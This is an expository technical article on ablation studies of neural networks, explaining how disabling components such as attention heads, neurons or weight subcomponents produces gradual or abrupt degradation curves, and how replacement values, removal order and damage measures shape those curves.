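# Graceful and catastrophic degradation when components of neural networks are ablated

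## Components, ablation and the degradation curve

Ablation is a method of studying a trained neural network by disabling part of it and measuring how its behaviour changes. As the experimenter disables more of the network, performance may fall gradually, or it may hold up for a long while and then collapse almost at once. Many researchers take a gradual fall as a sign that the network spreads its computation over many parts, and a sudden one as a sign that it depends on a few.

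### The parts of a network

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. The multipliers, called weights, are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input.

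Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the rest of the model as a stack of layers, or blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and brings in information from those positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each position's vector separately. When researchers refer to a transformer's neurons, they usually mean the hidden units of the MLP. Some models split the MLP into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token.

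The residual stream is the only channel that links a transformer's components across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of a token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each head and MLP block takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it.

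After the last layer the model multiplies the final sum by one more matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token. Because multiplication distributes over addition, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write those scores with a separate term for each component:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} A_{l,h}\,W_U \;+\; \sum_{l} F_{l}\,W_U \;+\; x\,W_U$$

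Here $A_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $F_l$ the output of that layer's MLP block, $x$ the token's starting vector and $W_U$ the final matrix. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream. Setting a component's output to zero removes its term. It also changes the input of every later component that draws on the stream, so the other terms may change too. For a head in an early layer, most of the effect may come indirectly, through its effect on later components.

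A component here is any part of a network that an experimenter can disable separately: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, an expert, or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of activations. Researchers choose some of these mainly because the architecture makes them easy to switch off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as one of the field's difficulties that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components.

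### Ablation and the "ablation study"

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, artificial or biological. In lesion studies, the biological counterpart, neuroscientists assume that a brain region helps produce a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation as the same reasoning applied to a model. Ablation replaces a component's output with another value, such as zero or the component's average. The remaining weights keep their trained values unless a study reports retraining the network.

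Most machine learning papers that announce an "ablation study" use the term in a different sense from the original. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) traces the word to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who proposed removing components from a complex system to find out what each contributes. According to the paper, the term now covers any deep learning experiment that justifies a design choice, and most of these experiments intervene before training. The designers leave out the new feature, train the system from scratch and show that it performs worse.

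Removing a component before training and ablating it afterward can give very different impressions of its importance. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in photographs, and its encoder is a stack of blocks that processes the image features. When DETR's designers removed every encoder block before training, the model lost 3.9 points of average precision. Hütten and colleagues zeroed a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention in a trained DETR, and it lost 39 points on a measure of how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. The measures differ, so the tenfold gap should not be taken literally. Still, one would expect a larger loss from damage after training, because a network trained without an encoder can learn to solve the task by other means.

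### Slopes and cliffs

A degradation curve plots performance against the number or share of components removed. For example, a model with a hundred components might answer 90% of a set of questions correctly (all numbers here are invented). With ten components removed it answers 84%, with twenty 77%, with thirty 71%, and so on down to guessing. A second model also starts at 90% and still answers 89% correctly with thirty components removed. Removing the thirty-fifth drops its accuracy to 8%, and further removals make no difference.

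The first model shows graceful degradation, a term used since the connectionist research of the 1980s. Its performance declines in small steps, and no single removal causes most of the loss. The second shows catastrophic collapse, which means that it loses most of its performance when slightly more of the network is removed.

In real networks, the same damage can produce differently shaped curves on different measures. Hütten and colleagues also removed 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the weights in the attention that DETR's decoder, the part that produces the boxes, uses to draw on the image features. They made a hundred random selections at each level. Box overlap declined steadily and was down 26 points at 50%, while the score for naming the objects stayed stable through 30% and dropped at 50%. They tested no levels between those two, so it is unclear how steep that drop was.

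Catastrophic forgetting happens during training, when a network that has learned one task learns a second and overwrites the weights on which the first depended. It is a different phenomenon from catastrophic collapse under ablation, because nothing is removed from the network. Forgetting is usually attributed to distribution, because tasks that share many weights interfere with one another, whereas in ablation distribution is usually thought to soften the damage.

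### One sum, computed three ways

The remaining terms are easiest to see in a toy case. Suppose a network's only task is to output 100, which it does by adding the outputs of a hundred components. Each component could supply 1. Alternatively, one component could supply the full 100 while the other ninety-nine supply nothing. Or component 1 could supply the full 100 with component 2 as a spare, which supplies 100 only if component 1 outputs nothing. The table gives the network's output, again with invented numbers, as an experimenter removes components in order from number 1.

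| Network | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred equal contributors | 100 | 99 | 98 | 50 |
| A single contributor | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A single contributor with a spare | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The hundred equal contributors are an example of distributed computation, in which many components each carry a small share of the function. The single contributor is a bottleneck, a component or small set of components that supplies something the function needs and no other part provides. If the experimenter removes components from number 100 downwards, the output of the network with the single contributor stays at 100 through ninety-nine removals and falls to 0 after the last, so the drop comes later but is just as steep.

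A spare provides redundancy, which means that any one of several components would suffice. People often confuse redundancy with distribution because both protect a network from damage. When a hundred components each contribute a small share, losing any of them reduces performance. With one spare, the first loss has no effect but leaves no protection against the next. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, an early study of this kind on trained image networks, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) credited redundant representations with making the networks somewhat robust to structural damage, an explanation based on spares rather than small shares.

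Component 2 is also a backup component, which means it matters little in the intact network but much more once another component is removed. An experimenter who removes one component at a time, restoring each before removing the next, will conclude that none of them matters. But removing components 1 and 2 together makes the output 0.

Backups in real models are less clear-cut than this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, on sentences that it must complete with the right name. It measures the margin by which the right name's score exceeds the wrong one's, which starts at 2.583. Ablating a known backup head reduces this margin by 0.047 when the main heads for the task are intact and by 0.104 when they are zeroed, while ablating random heads shows no such rise. The backups therefore contribute a little even when the main heads are intact,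 and their importance grows gradually to about twice its original level as the experimenters turn those heads down.

### The common inference

The general inference is that a smooth decline in performance under ablation means many components share the computation, while a sudden drop means the function passes through a bottleneck. The toy sum is consistent with this, since its hundred contributors produce a gradual decline and its single contributor produces a sudden drop. But in the toy sum we start with a known mechanism and derive the curve, whereas an experimenter has to infer the mechanism from the curve. That inference is safe only if no other mechanism could produce the same curve, which is the claim to test.

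The shape of the degradation curve matters to anyone who wants to explain a network by its parts. According to Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation identifies a mechanism's parts, their causal interactions and their organisation. If one attention head performs a function, the explanation can start with that head. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little to that function, and to others too, disabling one neuron disturbs many functions at once, and the effect is hard to interpret. If the curve reliably distinguished these cases, researchers could use it to decide which kind of explanation to look for before they had found any of the parts.

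Engineers sometimes claim directly that distributing information across neurons makes a network degrade gracefully. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) put each neuron on its own cheap microcontroller. They argue that training with dropout, which silences neurons at random, distributes information well enough to preserve accuracy when up to 15% of the neurons fail. Their network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so that is about three hidden neurons. They also offer a theorem, with a sketched proof, that losing a neuron changes the output by a bounded amount on average, but that amount could still be large.

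Researchers who study language models usually infer the mechanism from the shape of the degradation curve. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after the sequence A B A. Xu ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend to the position that holds the answer, then zeroed them cumulatively, strongest first. In OLMo 1B, a small open model, zeroing two heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, and zeroing more changed nothing. In Pythia 1B, zeroing three heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and accuracy reached zero only after eleven were zeroed. Xu takes the different shapes as evidence that OLMo relies on two sharply specialized heads and that Pythia has a distributed circuit.

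The evidence for that is thin. The test had 2,000 sequences, so OLMo fell from about twenty right answers to one. When Xu zeroed three randomly chosen heads in the same layers as OLMo's three most selective induction heads, accuracy rose to 2.20%, a larger change than the drop that is supposed to identify the specialists. "Distributed" also overstates how widely the work is spread in Pythia, where three of 128 heads account for 94% of the loss. By the definitions above, Pythia has a small bottleneck, with other heads accounting for the rest of the loss.

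The conclusion of an ablation study can also depend on the method of damage, not only on the network. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damages models that name pictures, to imitate the errors of people with aphasia, and measures how much the results vary with the choice of units within a layer. When the damage is added noise, the variation is 5.3% of the mean, and the paper concludes that the effects are distributed properties of the network. When values are set to zero instead, the variation is 23.6%, which the paper takes to mean that some groups of units are critical and others redundant.

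In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) concludes that the parts a capability needs are jointly necessary, because removing one does more damage than it would if each contributed an equal share. With $K$ equal shares, removing one part should leave $1 - 1/K$ of the capability, which is 50% to 83% for the two to six parts that Dong counted in small Pythia models. The median remaining across 32 cases was 17%, while removing a random other head left the capability intact. The conclusion may well be right, but Dong found the parts by removing heads one at a time and keeping those whose loss destroyed the capability, so the selection favours steep falls.

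Dong's follow-up on copying, another of the capabilities, shows how ablation results can change with further training. At the final checkpoints of two larger Pythia models, removing any single head left accuracy unchanged at 0.95, but removing the right group of three heads destroyed the capability. The single-head result alone would usually be taken to mean that copying had become widely distributed.

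## How components are removed and how the damage is measured

In the toy sum, a removed component contributed nothing. In a real network, later components still take an input from that spot, so the experimenter has to put some value there, and the choice of value affects the damage. The experimenter also chooses what counts as one component, the order in which components are removed, and what the vertical axis of the degradation curve measures. Any of these four choices can change the curve's shape, even when the network stays the same.

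### The replacement value

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on an input $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the output of the component under study. Let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter replaces $A(x)$ with a value $a$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. There are five common ways to choose $a$.

| Method | Value put in place of $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
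| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ for one random $X'$ |
| Counterfactual ablation | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$ |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,L(M_A(X,a),\,M(X))$ |

$X$ and $X'$ are independent random inputs from the task's data, and $L$ is a loss that grows as the damaged model's prediction moves away from the intact model's.

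Zeroing a component removes its term from the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces that term with a fixed vector, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A component whose output barely varies between inputs can therefore appear essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation, with massive activations as the extreme case.

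Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching. In the name task from the previous section, GPT-2 small gets a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The counterfactual is the same sentence with other names, so the replacement value keeps most of the component's information about the sentence except who is in it. Researchers have to design such pairs by hand for each task, and for many behaviours there is no obvious edit.

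Overwriting a component can do two kinds of harm, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about $x$ that $A(x)$ carried. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the model process $x$ as if it were some other input, or it may conflict with the intact components' outputs, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

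In their example, a classifier must tell two inputs apart and depends entirely on $A$ to do it. If the classifier loses $A$'s information and gives each label a probability of 0.5, its loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the value that $A$ takes on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The true information is absent in both cases. The inserted value is one that $A$ normally produces, so keeping activations within their usual range does not prevent spoofing.

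Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, and so they ask how well the model could do without the component. Optimal ablation answers this by a short proof. For any fixed value $a$, let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, L(M_A(X,a),\,M(X))$$

be the average loss after overwriting with $a$. By definition $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular $a$, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. Resample ablation draws $a$ at random, independently of the current input. Its loss is therefore an average of values $g(a)$, none of which is below $g(a^*)$, and the average cannot be below it either. Since $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the input than the other values do, whatever loss they cause beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on $x$ and may give some of it away.

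One experiment ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the name task. The loss is the divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over components | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
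| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for roughly nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation and two thirds of the damage under mean ablation. Zero ablation's ranking of which components matter also matches the ranking from the hand-designed counterfactuals only loosely. In the counterfactual column, the loss is close to the optimum for the median component but eight times the optimum on average. A few components must account for that gap, presumably those that carry the names, since there the counterfactual inserts a wrong name.

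An optimised constant may itself convey information. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, because every available value may carry some weak signal. I am more concerned about what the constant can legitimately carry, which is whatever the task's inputs have in common. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, starts the constant at the mean and then trains it for up to 1,000 steps on the task's own loss. If every prompt in the task calls for a name, such a constant can push the model towards names in general. A component that detects when a name is due would then look dispensable, although it is dispensable only within that task.

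The best constant also depends on which other components have been ablated, so a degradation curve needs a new optimisation at every point. With fifty of GPT-2 small's heads ablated, that means fitting fifty vectors of 64 numbers for each token position, which begins to resemble light retraining. Sometimes, though, zero is the right value. If a neuron runs on its own microcontroller and the chip fails, the neuron sends nothing, so setting its output to zero simulates the failure an engineer wants to understand.

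A network trained with dropout can learn to treat zero as neutral. Li and Janson observe that this makes zero ablation a fairer measure of deletion, but that dropout also encourages the network to spread its computation redundantly, which changes the network being studied.

The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them reduced performance by 40.6% and mean ablation reduced it by 36.3%, a difference within the variation between data samples. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block ranked highest for factual recall under zero, mean and swapped values, though the size of the effects differed.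 Zeroing usually does more damage than mean ablation, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly less when units in convolutional image networks were ablated cumulatively. A likely reason is that many units in such networks output zero on most inputs, so they rarely take their mean value.

The arbitrary choice of replacement value matters most when little of the network is left. This is the right-hand end of a degradation curve, where a cliff would often be. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that a prediction needs and found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zero ablation makes the surviving components look better than they are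 because it also silences every part of the model that opposed the answer. Li and Janson found a similar spread. With 1,000 connections of GPT-2 small left intact on the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

### The unit of removal

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 heads and about 37,000 MLP neurons. A curve of performance against the number of layers removed can only fall in twelve steps, and a sudden drop at one step might look gradual if the experimenter removed the same layer neuron by neuron. Counting components also hides differences in their size. García-Carrasco and colleagues count $4\,d\,d_{head}$ weights in a head and $2\,d\,d_{mlp}$ in an MLP block, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small that comes to about 197,000 weights per head and 4.7 million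 per block, so one block has as many weights as 24 heads.

Experimenters can also cut a single connection by overwriting a component's output only in the input to one later component. This is more precise than ablating the whole component, whose output may serve several purposes.

Removing a direction works differently, because a direction is not a part one can switch off. The experimenter takes the activation vector $h$, measures how far it extends along a unit vector $u$, and subtracts that much:

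$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u, \qquad \|h'\|^2 = \|h\|^2(1-\kappa^2)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $u$. *Centered Ablation* (2026) shows that removing one direction at the last layer also amplifies all the others, because the model normalises the vector's length before computing its scores. If $\kappa$ is 0.6, the subtraction shrinks the vector to 0.8 of its length, and the normalisation then scales up what remains by $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The rescaling itself doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it makes their probabilities more extreme.

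Parameter decomposition uses training to look for better units than the neurons, heads and layers that the architecture supplies. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, which splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, so that each input needs as few pieces as possible. The approach assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation needed for the search. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

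Their pieces, called subcomponents, are rank-one matrices: each one outputs a fixed direction, scaled by how far the input extends along another direction. For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's importance $g$, between 0 and 1. The procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a factor $m$ between $g$ and 1, and training penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore left intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. Some of the factors are random, and an adversary chooses the others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

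Checking that the output stays the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once is too weak a test, though it is easier. If, for example, one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant, even though removing either alone changes the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a sham decomposition with one piece for each training example, where each piece reproduces the model's output on that example alone. This decomposition passes the all-at-once test perfectly but reveals nothing about the network. Requiring that the unimportant pieces be removable in any combination rules it out, because leaving in another example's piece would change the output.

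The real decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are ever used and 205 matter at an average token position. Keeping only the subcomponents that matter at each position raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and its perplexity from about 15 to 19. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so measured by training progress, this seemingly mild increase undoes most of what training achieved.

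Bushnaq and colleagues say that they don't have to choose a replacement value because they work on weights. I doubt this, because scaling a piece of a weight matrix to zero sets that piece's contribution to zero, which is zero ablation. One of their own cases shows the familiar problem with zero ablation. When the model had to predict a closing angle bracket, they removed all but one of the relevant output subcomponents of the last attention layer, and the bracket's probability fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the one they had kept essentially destroyed the prediction. They suspect that this subcomponent works like a constant that sets the typical size of the activations, and performs no sophisticated computation.

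A decomposition can also miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms suffices, training can mark one as important and the other as unimportant, and every permitted combination of removals still leaves the output intact. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) confirmed this in a toy model built with redundant mechanisms, where a decomposition missed many of them. Its evidence on real models is preliminary. One decomposition seemed complete, and another seemed to omit some redundant parts.

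### The order of removal

Experimenters can rank components by removing each one alone, measuring the damage, and restoring the component before removing the next. To plot a curve of damage against the number of components removed, they have to leave earlier removals in place. They can remove components at random, in order of rank, or greedily, choosing each removal based on those already made.

Averaging over random removal orders can make an abrupt failure look gradual. In the toy network with a single contributor, that contributor remains after $k$ random removals with probability $1 - k/100$, so the output averaged over many random orders is $100 - k$. A network with a hundred equal contributors produces the same line. The single-contributor network's output drops abruptly in each run, but the drops occur at different points, so the average declines steadily. Only the individual runs,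 or the spread between them, can distinguish the two networks.

When units are ranked and removed in order, the same network can appear graceful or brittle depending on which end of the ranking is removed first. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, ranked the units in a deep layer of an image classifier by how strongly they respond to one class of pictures. When they removed the most active units first, accuracy on that class declined continuously to chance level. When they removed the least active first, accuracy typically rose slowly through most of the removals and then dropped abruptly.

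Zhao and Zhang use the area between the two curves to measure how few units a class depends on. The area was smaller in networks trained on data with more random labels, where a network must memorise examples one by one and needs more units.

Ranking components by ablating them one at a time is often the only feasible approach. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger models have far more. But the damage from removing several components together is not the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the bracket example, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated two MLP subcomponents separately, and the probability fell from 0.547 to 0.158 in one case and 0.243 in the other. Those losses sum to 0.693, which exceeds the original probability, while removing both left 0.046. The sum overstates the joint damage because each ablation disables much of the same computation.

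Ablating one component at a time ranks backup components too low. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this effect on the known backup heads for the name task. Its score is the chance that a ranking places a random backup head above a random other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Rankings from single ablations scored between 0.603, with zeros as the replacement value, and 0.753, with means. Ablating the main heads first and then ranking the rest scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement value tried. Choosing a better replacement value therefore helps a little, but not as much as ablating the right components together.

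Greedy removal tests each component in a model that already lacks the components deleted earlier. García-Carrasco and colleagues start at the last layer and work backwards. They ablate a component, measure how much further the predictions diverge from the intact model's, and delete it permanently if the increase is below a threshold. They removed up to 82.77% of GPT-2 small's parameters this way for single tasks. If two heads are interchangeable, the procedure deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other, so it doesn't wrongly treat both as unnecessary. Which head survives depends on the order of testing, however, and working forwards could leave a different set of components. The threshold also applies to each step rather than to the total, so at a threshold of 0.01, deleting 150 components could add up to a divergence of nearly 1.5 even though each increase was small.

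### The measure of damage

For a language model the basic measure is the loss on each token, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer has the highest score, and the margin is the distance by which it leads its strongest rival, or trails it if negative. All of these compare the model with the truth. A fifth measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the damaged model's probabilities $q$ with the intact model's $p$ over all tokens $v$:

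$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, whereas the margin between their scores changes from the first removal. Divergence from the intact model is even more sensitive because it includes every change in output, even improvements. Removing idle units made Zhao and Zhang's classifier more accurate, but a divergence curve would have shown the same removals as damage. Li and Janson nevertheless prefer divergence for explaining a model. A model may do worse on one task so that it can do better on others, and an experimenter who measures only accuracy could remove the parts responsible for that tradeoff and call the result an explanation.

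A natural benchmark for perplexity is a model that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary. With $V$ tokens, this model assigns the correct token a probability of $1/V$, so its loss is $\ln V$ and its perplexity is $V$. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so the benchmark loss is about 10.8.

Damaged models can do much worse than that, and ignorance is not enough to explain it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens:

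$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct tokens. If it exceeds the vocabulary size $V$, that mean is below $1/V$, the probability each token would get under a uniform distribution. A model with no information about the text can reach a perplexity of $V$ by predicting uniformly, and one that retains only token frequencies will do better. A model does worse than $V$ only by putting too much probability on wrong tokens. At a perplexity of $100V$, the correct tokens get, on geometric average, a hundredth of the uniform probability, and setting all the model's final scores to zero would lower its perplexity to $V$.

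This is the mark of spoofing, as described above. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so if a disturbance raises a wrong token's score to 20 above the right one's, the wrong token becomes almost 500 million times as probable as the right one. A perplexity slightly above $V$ may reflect only a mild preference for wrong tokens, but a perplexity in the millions means that the model is confidently wrong on at least some tokens.

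Perplexity can be very high even when a model fails on only some tokens. Suppose an ablated model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 on half the tokens and one in a trillion on the other half. Its perplexity is about 1.3 million, but its accuracy is 50%. Someone who plotted only perplexity would wrongly conclude that the model could no longer predict any tokens.

Divergence can also be compared with the score of a uniform guess. If $q$ is uniform, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ equals $\ln V$ minus the entropy of $p$, so it cannot exceed $\ln V$. Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. With the intact model's predictions as $p$, the order used in their loss, a uniform guess would score at most 10.8. The adversary had therefore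 found removals that made the model confidently wrong, using only subcomponents that the decomposition had classed as unnecessary. The researchers accept that robustness at this level is poor, but they do not want it to be complete, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference that ordinary ablations would never bring out.

Circuit studies often rescale performance so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully ablated one 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$, the set of components left running, in this way:

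$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the study's measure, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The result looks like a percentage of the mechanism, but it depends on all the earlier choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the best-known circuit for the name task, which its discoverers had reported as achieving 87% of the intact model's margin. Ablating with resampled values instead of means lowered the score. Cutting connections instead of whole components, at specific token positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

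For a reader to interpret a degradation curve, the study behind it has to report at least the following:

- The replacement value, the data behind any average, and any token positions left untouched. In the rescoring of the name circuit, faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.
- The unit, and what share of the weights one step removes.
- The order, whether the experimenters ranked the components again after each removal, and the individual runs if the order was random.
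- The damage from removing equally many random components of the same kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its circuits with 100 random sets of the same size.
- The intact model's score, the score for guessing, and at least two measures, one of which does not depend on the right answer coming first.
- How far the intervention moved the activations from their usual range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives the change in direction and in length, and shows that an equally large disturbance one token further on had almost no effect.

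## What curve shapes simple models predict

A measured degradation curve is easier to interpret when compared with the curves of systems whose mechanisms we know. The five systems below are simple enough to work out by hand. In each, we switch off each component independently with probability $f$, so $f$ is also the expected fraction of components removed. Performance is 1 for the intact system and 0 for one that has failed.

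### One essential unit

As shown above, if only one component out of a hundred matters, the average over random removals is the straight line $1-f$, the same as for a hundred equal contributors.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses a system with one essential unit and a system with $n$ equal contributors as its worst and best cases of fault tolerance. If each unit fails with a small probability $p$, the mean loss is $p$ in both systems, but the variance is about $p$ with one essential unit and about $p/n$ with $n$ equal contributors. For $n=100$ and $p=0.1$, the exact standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.03. The equal contributors give an output near 0.9 in every run, while the essential unit gives 1 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the other.

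### A hundred contributors and a threshold

Suppose that each of a hundred components adds 1 to the right answer's score, and that a rival answer has a fixed score of 60 that doesn't depend on these components. The right answer's margin starts at 40 and shrinks by 1 with each removal. The model is correct only while the margin is positive, so accuracy is perfect through 39 removals and drops to zero at the 40th, whatever the order. The accuracy curve has this cliff even though the right answer's score is spread evenly across all the components, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

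Adding components makes this cliff sharper, so a large distributed network can collapse within a smaller share of removals than a small one. With 100 components and $f=0.4$, the number of survivors varies around 60 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.4\times0.6}\approx4.9$, so averaging over random failures spreads the cliff across roughly ten removals, or a tenth of the system. With 10,000 components and a rival at 6,000, the standard deviation is 49, only half a percent of the system.

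A real test set contains easy and hard inputs, and this smooths the cliff. If each input has its own rival score, it also has its own margin, and it stays right until the number of removals $k$ reaches that margin:

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \text{share of inputs whose intact margin exceeds } k$$

If the margins are spread evenly between 20 and 60, accuracy stays perfect for the first 20 removals, then falls in a straight line to zero at 60. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100, accuracy again follows the line $1-f$. Each input still fails abruptly, and the decline is gradual because the test inputs have different margins.

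### Ten stages in series

Suppose a task has ten steps, each done by a different component, and each step after the first needs the output of the one before. The system works only if all ten components survive, which has probability $(1-f)^{10}$. That is 0.60 at $f=0.05$, 0.35 at $f=0.1$ and 0.11 at $f=0.2$. The average curve is smooth and steep, but in each run performance again drops from 1 to 0 when the first of the ten components fails.

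The same curve can arise without any bottleneck. Suppose each stage is instead a layer of a hundred components that each pass on a hundredth of the signal. If a share $f$ of every layer is removed, each layer passes on $1-f$ of the signal it receives, and $(1-f)^{10}$ of the original signal remains after all ten. Every run now follows the average curve closely, and the steepness comes only from depth.

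Real layers don't necessarily pass on damage in proportion to what they receive. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) studies random bit-flips in stored weights and models a deep network as a chain in which the errors from each layer may shrink, add up roughly linearly, or grow.

### Three full copies

If three components can each do the whole job, removing one or two has no effect, and the system fails only when all three are gone. If each component is removed independently with probability $f$, average performance is $1-f^3$, which is 0.999 at $f=0.1$, 0.875 at $f=0.5$ and 0.27 at $f=0.9$.

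This assumes that the network can use any surviving copy. If it instead takes the median of the three outputs, and a removed copy outputs zero, it needs two surviving copies, and its performance at $f=0.5$ is 0.5. If it adds the outputs, losing one copy reduces the total by a third, and the copies behave like equal contributors.

The protection also depends on what is copied. The ten-stage chain can be tripled in two ways, each with thirty components:

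$$\text{three whole chains: } 1-\big(1-(1-f)^{10}\big)^3 \qquad\qquad \text{each stage tripled: } (1-f^3)^{10}$$

The design with three whole chains still works 94% of the time at $f=0.05$, but only 0.3% of the time at $f=0.5$, where the design with tripled stages works 26% of the time. Three complete copies of a long computation can look quite brittle under random removal because scattered damage usually hits every copy somewhere.

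### Averaging noisy copies

In the last system, each component outputs the same signal $\mu$ plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network averages the outputs. With $m$ components left, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\mu\sqrt m/\sigma$. This ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{1-f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of components removed. Removing half the components lowers it by 29%, and removing three quarters halves it.

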